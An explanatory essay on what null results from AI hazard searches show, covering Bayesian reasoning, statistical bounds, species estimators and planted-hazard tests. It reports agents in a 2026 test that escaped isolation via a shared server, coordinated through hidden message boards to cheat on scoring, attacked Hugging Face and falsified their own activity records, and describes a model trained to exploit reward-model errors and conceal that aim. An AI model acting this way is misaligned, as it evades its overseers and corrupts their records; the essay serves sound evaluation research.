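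When somebody thinks of a new hazard, the staff have to assign it some of the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors take out of the old catch-all and treat as an explicit possible cause of a patient's symptoms. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old hypotheses keep their probabilities relative to one another. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule for new theories also preserves these ratios. If the developer's staff think of an area D and move 1 of the catch-all's 3 points to it, areas A, B and C stay at 6, 3 and 1.

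The rule does not determine how much probability the new area should get. It can also be wrong about the old areas, because a new idea sometimes changes how people see the rest of the list. Earman also worried that if each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, less remains for the next. Later theories then start with ever smaller probabilities, however often the earlier lists proved incomplete.

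### The no-alternatives argument

Staff who cannot describe the unlisted hazards may still be able to reason about how many there are. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) analyse a similar inference, which scientists sometimes make when they trust a theory because they have searched hard for an alternative and found none. From the 1980s, particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, part of the accepted account of how particles acquire mass. They strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it, because nothing else they knew of could account for the data.

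Failure to find an alternative is not something the theory itself predicts. Dawid and colleagues therefore connect the two through the unknown number of alternatives. If there are few alternatives, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right. "Right" here means consistent with all past and future observations. The proof needs five assumptions:

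- Once the number of alternatives is known, the failure to find one gives no further information about whether the theory is right.
- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of finding them, which includes the scientists' skill and resources.
- Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right.
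- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number makes it less likely both that scientists find none, at some level of difficulty, and that the theory is right.

Write *y*ᵢ for the probability that there are *i* alternatives and *q*ⱼ for the probability of difficulty level *j*. Let *t*ᵢ be the chance that the theory is right if there are *i* alternatives, and *f*ᵢⱼ the chance that scientists then find none at difficulty *j*. The probability that the theory is right and no alternative turns up, minus the product of the two separate probabilities, equals

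½ Σ *q*ⱼ*y*ᵢ*y*ₖ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢⱼ − *f*ₖⱼ),

where the sum runs over all *i*, *j* and *k*. The two brackets never have opposite signs, because both chances fall or stay level as the number of alternatives rises. So no term is negative, and the fifth assumption makes at least one positive. The failed search therefore raises the probability that the theory is right. The result still holds for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

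In a search for AI risks, the hazards take the place of the alternatives, and their number matters in its own right. A second theorem proved by Dawid and colleagues implies that a null result lowers the expected number of hazards if a large number of hazards makes a null result less likely. Nobody has to describe the hazards, so the theorem covers unlisted ones too.

The theorem does not determine how far the number should fall. Dawid and colleagues raise the main objection themselves: a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and it may be stronger evidence for that than for there being little to find. In AI, a null result may mean that the testers are bad at finding hazards.

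Philosophers have since disagreed about how often the argument has much force. Tushar Menon, in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), argued that it matters only if people choose implausible priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid answered in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field. The original article had suggested basing these priors on the field's record. If similar theories in the same field have repeatedly made correct predictions, those theories probably had few alternatives, and scientists can start from that estimate for the new one. An AI developer could use the same method if it had a record of earlier null results and knew how many had held up, but without such a record Dawid's reply is of little help.

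The assumption that the difficulty of the search and the number of hazards are independent is also doubtful for AI. A more capable model may have more hazards and also be harder to search, for instance because some hazards appear only in tasks that last for days. The models a sponsor most wants reassurance about may therefore be the ones whose testers are most likely to miss something. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, identifies the same independence assumption in the original proof and proves a more general version of the theorem.

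### A model that counts hazards

A simple model shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the number of serious hazards in an AI system follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events occur when there are many independent chances for one. The developer does not know the mean, which reflects how prone such systems are to hazards, and describes its uncertainty with a Gamma(2,1) distribution. This distribution has an average of 2, so the developer expects two hazards, but also sees a 26 per cent chance that the mean is below 1 and a 9 per cent chance that it is above 4.

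The testers find each hazard with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If they find *k* hazards, the developer's distribution for the mean becomes Gamma(2 + *k*, 1.6), which has an average of (2 + *k*)/1.6. The testers miss 40 per cent of hazards, so the expected number still unfound is

0.4 × (2 + *k*)/1.6 = (2 + *k*)/4.

After a null result, the developer should expect the system to have 0.5 hazards. After three finds, it should expect 1.25 more beyond those three, because each find suggests that systems of this type are prone to hazards. The null result also lowers the chance that the system has at least one hazard from 75 per cent to 36 per cent.

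If the developer knew that the mean was exactly 2, the expected number of unfound hazards would be 0.8 whatever the testers found. In that case each hazard occurs independently, so finding one gives no information about the others. Only a better search would reduce the expected number left, for example to 0.2 with a detection probability of 0.9. The testers' findings therefore affect the estimate of what they missed only because the developer is unsure how hazard-prone the system is.

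Now suppose the developer doesn't know how good the search was, and the detection probability is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.05. A good search finds nothing 39 per cent of the time and a poor one 91 per cent. After a null result, the probability that the search was good is therefore 0.39/(0.39 + 0.91), or about 30 per cent. On average, 0.5 hazards remain if the search was good and 1.81 if it was poor, so the weighted average is about 1.4.

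| Hazards found | Expected unfound, mean known to be 2 | Expected unfound, search known to be good | Expected unfound, search quality unknown | Probability that the search was good, quality unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.3 | Over 99% |

The null result is still good news about the system, because it lowers the expected number of hazards from 2 to 1.4. But much of its effect is to lower the developer's opinion of the testers, so the chance that the system has at least one hazard is still about 61 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if the developer had known the search was good.

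A developer in this position should expect fewer undiscovered hazards if the testers find one hazard than if they find none, assuming it can fix the one they find. Finding a hazard is evidence that the testers can detect hazards, and this outweighs the evidence that the system is prone to them. If the developer starts out more than about 87 per cent sure that the search is good, it should instead expect fewer undiscovered hazards when the testers find none.

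If the same testers search again and find nothing, the expected number of hazards falls only from 1.4 to about 1.3, assuming the second search had an independent chance of finding each hazard. Evidence that the first search was good would lower it to 0.5. A developer with money for only one more step should therefore consider checking how good the testers are instead of paying them to search again.

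The figures rest on convenient assumptions. Real hazards differ in how easy they are to find, and several may share a cause, so finding one can lead testers to the rest. The choice of 0.05 for the poor search also matters, because a poor search would weaken the null result less if it found half as many hazards as a good one than if it found almost none.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that works on a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they could all fetch software from a shared server called Artifactory, and they found that they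 could also leave messages there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did with the messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

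Some people at OpenAI already knew of the hazard. Researchers there told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using one in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop.

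When the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, according to OpenAI's technical report. Engineers rebuilt the server, which wiped the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new board. For those leaders, coordination between isolated agents was still part of the catch-all, although colleagues had already seen it happen.

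A detection probability has to include the chances of recognising and reporting a hazard as well as seeing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers have a 90 per cent chance of seeing a hazard, a 50 per cent chance of then recognising it as serious and a 40 per cent chance of then getting the warning to somebody who can act. The chance that the sponsor hears of it is the product of the three, 18 per cent. A sponsor who assumes a detection probability of 90 per cent would read far too much into hearing nothing.

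Even people who knew that an attack had happened struggled to imagine what it involved. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was "very wrong about going in". She had seen reports of agents leaving notes for each other, but thought they might be a garbled account of something more ordinary. She had also assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several others. This is one person's account, and she had little information at the time, but it shows that people can have a name for a hazard without having imagined its scale or how it works.

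It is unclear whether any published assessment before July had looked for coordination among supposedly isolated agents. OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings concerns its own training runs, tests and security alerts. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. The attack therefore cannot serve as an example of a published null result that turned out to be false, because there may have been no search to produce one.

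A search for this hazard would also have needed the right conditions. The agents shared a server, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them at about the same time. Many faced tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An assessor who tested agents one at a time, each on its own server, could not have seen them coordinate, however many trials the assessor ran.

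After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its old training records and found rare cases of agents communicating through improvised channels. The serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had become much more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had tuned its review methods to behaviour it already knew about from the incident, so the review gives little idea of how likely anyone was to notice the signs in the records beforehand.

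METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. Its search for subtler tampering produced a null result. METR acknowledges that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but argues that it would then have expected to see attempts of intermediate sophistication too. This is a good way to make a null result more informative, because it identifies something that a hidden hazard would probably leave behind. However, the result is weakened by METR's reliance on AI agents to read most of the material, since they had missed some of the known cases.

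OpenAI now plans to define warning signs for unauthorised coordination between agents, which moves this hazard from the catch-all for unlisted hazards to the list. It also plans audits for kinds of failure that its existing tests do not cover. How much it should leave in the catch-all depends on how the hazard was identified. If somebody had only thought of it, the catch-all could shrink by whatever the new entry received. But an actual attack is also evidence about how many other hazards there are.

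The model illustrates how strong that evidence could be for a developer that had received a null result and was unsure how good its testers were. If each remaining hazard has the same small chance of causing an incident, and one of them causes one, the probability that the search was good falls from 30 per cent to 11 per cent, because a poor search leaves more hazards that could cause incidents. The expected number of other hazards still unfound rises from 1.4 to 2.5, which is more than the developer expected before the search.

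## Measuring how much the search covered

Sponsors usually know how much work went into a search, such as 300 hours or 2,000 prompts. To update on a null result, they need to know how likely that work was to reveal a hazard, and hours are a poor guide to this. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed another program many generated inputs and check for faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a Google service that generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects and gave each project roughly the same time. Fuzzing stopped making progress on some projects after a few hours but continued to make progress on others for days, so an extra day of testing revealed much more about some programs than others.

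Without a better measure, people rely on experience. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk (the risk that remains after the search) was acceptable, so individual security researchers decided when to stop.

### Clean trials and the rule of three

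The simplest calculation treats a search as a series of independent trials. If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts all get harmless answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Testers who see no harmful answers in *n* trials can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above this bound, testers would see no harmful answers in *n* trials less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95 per cent.

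In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to make a model do something harmful. If a model gives no harmful answers to these prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. At that rate, a model that answered a million similar prompts a day would give 5,700 harmful answers a day.

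To update its estimate, the developer needs a likelihood ratio rather than a bound. Suppose the model's harm rate is either 0.1 per cent, which the developer considers too high, or 0.05 per cent, which it would accept. The likelihood ratio of 520 clean answers is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77. If the developer started with a 10 per cent probability that the rate was too high, that probability should fall to 7.9 per cent. Getting it below the developer's limit of 5 per cent would take about 1,500 clean answers in total.

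The result is weak partly because the two rates are close. If the alternative were a model that never gives harmful answers, the likelihood ratio would be 0.59. But the result is weak mainly because harm is rare under both hypotheses, so a clean run is unsurprising either way. The table uses Kaur's figures to show how quickly the evidence weakens as harm becomes rarer.

| Harm rates compared | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean answers | Clean answers needed to halve the odds | Clean answers needed to cut the odds tenfold |
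|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

When harm is fairly common, a run with no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than a run with one. If the rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, a single harmful answer among 520 makes the lower rate more likely, because a model with the higher rate should have given about five. If the rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent, one harmful answer raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, a bigger shift than a clean run produces. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, since they can support claims about common harms. But for a harm rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 independent prompts with no harmful answers could not halve the odds of that rate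 against a rate half as high.

Kaur, the paper's only author, works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. The paper is a preprint from July 2026, but readers can check its mathematics, which Kaur acknowledges is elementary. Kaur assumes the harm rates, so the calculations show what a test of a given size could establish, not how safe any model is.

### What counts as one trial

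The rule of three assumes independent trials, so testers have to decide what counts as one trial (the trial unit). A prompt is often too small a unit because test writers produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 to roughly 2 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

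Prompts from skilled testers depend on each other more strongly, because the testers read each answer before they write the next prompt. Kaur counts such a series of prompts, or campaign, as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial needs a different tester or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. If the developer's testers sent 2,000 prompts in 40 campaigns of 50, the rule of three would give 3/40, so they could say only that the next campaign has at most about a 7.5 per cent chance of finding a hazard.

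One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a campaign gets harmful answers from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it gets none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, because the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9. If unsafe models gave harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05 per cent, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to shift the odds as far. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and even five failed campaigns shift the odds less than one did in the first example. A sponsor therefore needs to know how often a campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

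These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers can measure the 90 per cent figure on a model with a known fault, but to measure the 10 per cent figure they need a model they already know to be acceptable.

Confusion about units also affects published results. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led its Claude 2 model to give an answer worse than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. Kaur points out that outsiders therefore cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

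Even a correct count applies only to the kind of prompts that the testers used. If they write only in English and the model is dangerous only in Welsh, any number of English trials could find no harm even though almost every Welsh conversation would be harmful. To apply the bound to real use, the developer needs a linking assumption, a claim about how the test prompts relate to the prompts users will send. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so this does not show whether the benchmarks resemble what real attackers write.

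### Counting kinds of behaviour

The rule of three uses only the fact that a null result contains no harmful answers. But the testers also saw a lot of harmless behaviour, and their notes show whether new kinds of behaviour were still appearing when they stopped.

Biologists have worked on this problem since the early 1940s. After two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the British naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find on a return trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes this from two related questions: how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species, and how many species exist in total. Someone planning a search for AI hazards may want answers to all three.

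Suppose the developer's testers send 2,000 independent probes and sort the responses by kind of behaviour. None of the kinds is hazardous. The testers see 30 kinds once, 12 twice and the rest more often.

They can estimate the novelty rate, the chance that the next probe shows a kind of behaviour they have not yet seen. Of the 2,000 probes, 30 each showed a kind of behaviour that appeared in none of the other 1,999. The next probe should therefore have about a 30 in 2,000, or 1.5 per cent, chance of showing a new kind. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It equals *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the number of probes.

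The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate of how many kinds remain unseen. If every kind were equally common and the number of sightings of each followed a Poisson distribution with mean λ, then out of *N* kinds testers would expect to see

- *N*e^(−λ) kinds never,
- *N*λe^(−λ) kinds once, and
- *N*λ²e^(−λ)/2 kinds twice.

Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so the testers can estimate the number of unseen kinds as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If some kinds are rarer than others, the true number is likely to be higher, so statisticians treat the formula as a lower bound. Here it gives 900/24 = 37.5, or at least 37 unseen kinds, though this bound is an estimate from small counts. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a corrected version, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂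 + 1)), to estimate how many useful pieces of prompt wording their searches had missed. In the developer's case, it gives about 33 unseen kinds.

The testers can also use the formulas in Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* to predict what more probes would find. Another 2,000 should reveal about 21 new kinds and lower the novelty rate to 0.67 per cent.

| Question | Estimate after 2,000 probes |
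|---|---|
| How often could a probe show a hazard? | At most 0.15% (95% bound) |
| How often will a probe show a new kind of behaviour? | 1.5% |
| How many kinds remain unseen? | At least 37 |
| How many new kinds would another 2,000 probes show? | 21 |

The rule of three gives the tighter limit on hazards, 0.15 per cent. But that limit would be the same whether the testers had seen only three kinds of behaviour in all 2,000 probes or something new in every probe. The novelty rate distinguishes these cases. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, about one probe in 67 was still showing something new when the testers stopped. The null result does not show that these new behaviours are harmless, since the 0.15 per cent limit would still allow one in ten of them to be hazardous.

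The two species estimates together suggest how easily the search could have missed a hazard. If 37.5 unseen kinds share the 1.5 per cent equally, each one appears about once in 2,500 probes. A search of 2,000 probes would miss a hazard that rare 45 per cent of the time. There could also be more unseen kinds, each rarer, and the testers would then miss a typical one more often.

### Evidence from fuzzing, and its limits

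Böhme's *STADS* brought these methods into software testing, where the novelty rate is called the discovery probability. It treats each input a fuzzer generates as a captured animal, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, as the animal's species. Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and compared the estimates with what the fuzzer went on to find. He reports that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, and that both improved as the campaigns grew longer.

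Böhme argues that species statistics can estimate the total probability of unseen behaviour even if software's behaviour does not change smoothly between inputs, because they make no prediction about any particular input. Some computer scientists had doubted that such estimates were possible. John Rushby argued that tests provide little information about untried inputs because software lacks the continuity of a bridge, which an engineer can test at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them.

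One can easily defeat the method by designing a program with a fault that appears only for one input in a trillion. Böhme replies that typical programs are not like this. That is less reassuring for an AI developer, because someone could deliberately train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase. A random probe would almost never trigger the misbehaviour, and the novelty rate would correctly be close to zero, but anyone who knew the phrase could trigger the misbehaviour every time.

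The estimates also assume that the testers' methods stay the same during the search. AFL breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced something interesting. Böhme's experiments suggest that the resulting bias is manageable for AFL, but human testers may change their methods much more. When they see something odd, they often repeat the test to confirm it. If they had repeated each of the 30 behaviours seen once and counted the repeats, *f*₁ and the estimated novelty rate would both be zero, although the testers had explored nothing new. They should leave such repeats out of the count.

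Testers can check for this bias as they go. After 1,000 probes, they can predict how many new kinds they will find in the next 1,000 and compare the prediction with the result. Predictions become less reliable further ahead. Eriksson cites a proof that the range of useful prediction, measured in multiples of the original search, grows only with the logarithm of that search's size. Predicting beyond that range requires an assumption about how common the rare kinds are.

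Eriksson also thinks it is more plausible that different days of butterfly collecting are independent than that different butterflies are, since members of a species gather in the same places. In an extreme case, all the animals on an island live in one cave. An expedition finds either every species or none, so a report of no animals gives very little idea of how many there are. AI hazards could cluster similarly. If several appear only when a model has access to a certain tool, testers who never provide the tool will miss them all. Testers who probe in campaigns should therefore record how many campaigns showed each kind of behaviour.

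More probing will not reveal hazards that the method cannot reach or recognise. Böhme gives the example of a phone app fault that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find it, and estimates based on the fuzzer's results leave it out, along with any faults that the fuzzer triggers but its checking software misses. The novelty rate therefore describes what this search would find if it continued, or what an attacker with similar tools and no more resources would find.

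### How finely to sort, and whether to compare lists

The testers' figures for the same transcripts depend on what they count as a separate kind of behaviour. If they treat every differently worded response as its own kind, all 2,000 probes may show something seen only once, and the novelty rate is 100 per cent. If they use only the categories "helpful", "refusal" and "nonsense", they will soon see each one many times, and the rate is zero.

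Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They divided two people's recordings into 1,533 short segments. Sorting these by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and then adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Each refinement increased the estimated share of real use that fell into states with too little data. They also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis, and diagnoses with fewer than five examples made up about 95 per cent of the total probability. The arithmetic of sorting is the same for language models, though neither dataset comes from them.

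How finely to sort behaviours into categories depends on the purpose. A developer, for example, could sort them by the fix they would need. The testers should choose the categories before they see the results, because otherwise a sponsor who wants a low novelty rate can get one by merging categories afterwards.

Another common estimate comes from comparing the findings of two independent teams. Ecologists call this capture-recapture because they first used it to count animals by marking, releasing and recatching them. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 15 are probably about half of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 30. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about five remain to be found.

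If both lists are empty, the formula becomes zero times zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A common correction adds one to each number before the calculation and subtracts one at the end. The corrected estimate is zero hazards, but it would also be zero if neither team had searched at all. Two null results can still be stronger evidence than one, but only if the sponsor has another way to estimate how likely each team was to find something.

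The teams could instead compare the harmless behaviours they saw. A small overlap would suggest that each had missed much of what the model does. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because two teams with the same training and tools may miss the same behaviours. Spangher and colleagues used three sources of prompt wording and still say that their estimate covers only what those sources could have produced.

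### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When the developer knows what kind of failure it fears, testers can learn more from a test with no failures by looking at how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt its elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a test and use the highest values to predict how high it will be for the worst prompt once many more people use the model.

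Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. In this method, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The next two values are about 2.7 and 1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing. (These figures are invented, and the actual method fits a line through the ten highest values.)

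Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. In most tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than generating and grading thousands of answers, but it misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

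An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but the rule of three gives no forecast, only an upper limit. The main assumption is that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may break this assumption by adapting their prompts to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses how much sampling it takes to measure elicitation probabilities properly. The researchers first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

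To avoid sampling so many answers, they alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

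Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another AI model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. One model, Phi-4, had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one rewrite of the same question, the chance was 19 per cent. Testers who find that one prompt is safe have therefore learned little about other prompts with the same meaning.

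Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show how a stable overall failure rate can conceal prompts that fail only occasionally. They sampled five answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 prompts, and 4,923 of the prompts produced no failures. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 prompts, or 16 per cent, failed at least once. Yet the overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent. A prompt that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of passing all five trials, but a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 150.

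They also trained a program to predict which clean prompts were most likely to fail later. The top tenth of its list contained about a quarter of the hidden failures. A tester with limited money could start there, but the program learned from prompts that had already failed, so it would have nothing to learn from after a search that found no failures.

The counts in both studies depend on AI judges that classify answers as harmful or harmless. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then sampling 10,000 answers to a prompt gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge agreed with a human on 80 per cent of 200 answers. Some of the hidden failures may therefore be judging errors. The judges also check only for kinds of harm that somebody has specified, so none of these forecasts covers the catch-all.

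### The fraction of a vast space

Astronomers working on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have also had to explain what decades of null results mean. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar described the search space for radio signals using eight dimensions, including a signal's direction, distance, frequency and strength. They then calculated what fraction of that space several large searches had covered between them. The fraction was comparable to the volume of a large hot tub or a small swimming pool relative to all of Earth's oceans. Finding no fish in that much seawater would not show that the oceans were empty.

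The fraction is so small because the shares covered in each dimension multiply together. A search that covers half the range in each of eight dimensions covers only 1/256 of the whole space. Likewise, if testers of an AI model tried half of the relevant languages, half of the tools the model can use, half of the realistic task lengths and half of the ways users might set it up, they would cover a sixteenth of the combinations.

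Testing a small fraction of the possible prompts can be enough. Pollsters can estimate the views of a whole country from a few thousand randomly chosen people. Similarly, testers can use 2,000 random probes to estimate an upper limit on how often a model causes harm, however many possible prompts there are. The fraction matters when testers can't sample at random from all possible prompts, or when they are looking for something that only a small share of prompts would reveal.

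For AI, coverage means the share of the space searched, weighted by how likely each part is to hold a hazard. An unweighted volume counts all parts equally, so a team that concentrates on the areas most likely to hold hazards may have better coverage than its volume suggests. The result also depends on where the searchers draw the boundaries of the space, and Wright, Kanodia and Lubar published their code so that others could recalculate it with different boundaries.

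AI testers could publish a similar calculation, but deciding which dimensions to include is harder for them than for radio astronomers, who know from physics how a signal can vary. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a developer listing the dimensions of its search might well have left out the number of agents sharing a server. If it had then tested only one agent at a time, that gap would not have lowered its coverage figure.

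## Checking the searchers with planted hazards

To estimate how often its searchers would miss a hazard, a developer can give them models in which it has planted hazards. A planted hazard is a positive control, like the known dose of a drug that a laboratory adds to a blood sample to confirm that its test can detect the drug.

One group trains a hazard into some models and checks that those models show it. A second group searches the models in its usual way, without knowing what the hazards are or which models have them. Some of the models should be clean, because otherwise searchers who reported a hazard in every model would get a perfect score. The share of planted hazards that the searchers find estimates their detection probability, and the share of clean models in which they report a hazard estimates their false alarm rate.

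The idea comes from software testing. *Software Quality* credits it to Harlan Mills of IBM, who proposed in 1972 that one member of a test team insert a known number of faults into a program for the others to find. He assumed that testers would find the same share of real faults as of planted ones. In an example from *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If those 219 are also 73 per cent of the real faults, the program had 300 real faults, and 81 are still undiscovered.

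Like the comparison of two teams' lists, this calculation does not work after a null result, because it gives zero however good the testers are. But the developer can still use the 73 per cent as a detection probability and update its own prior with the formula given earlier. It should also allow for luck. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method, which are very wide when only a few faults are planted.

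### Three tests of AI auditors

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in one model. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned to aim for high scores in general. The researchers also trained it to hide this aim.

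The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. After a period of free investigation, Anthropic gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the others that shared it. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The fourth team, which Anthropic gave no access to the training data, failed. Many outside testers also lack this access, so that result may be the most relevant to them, but it comes from only one team. The game had no clean model, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

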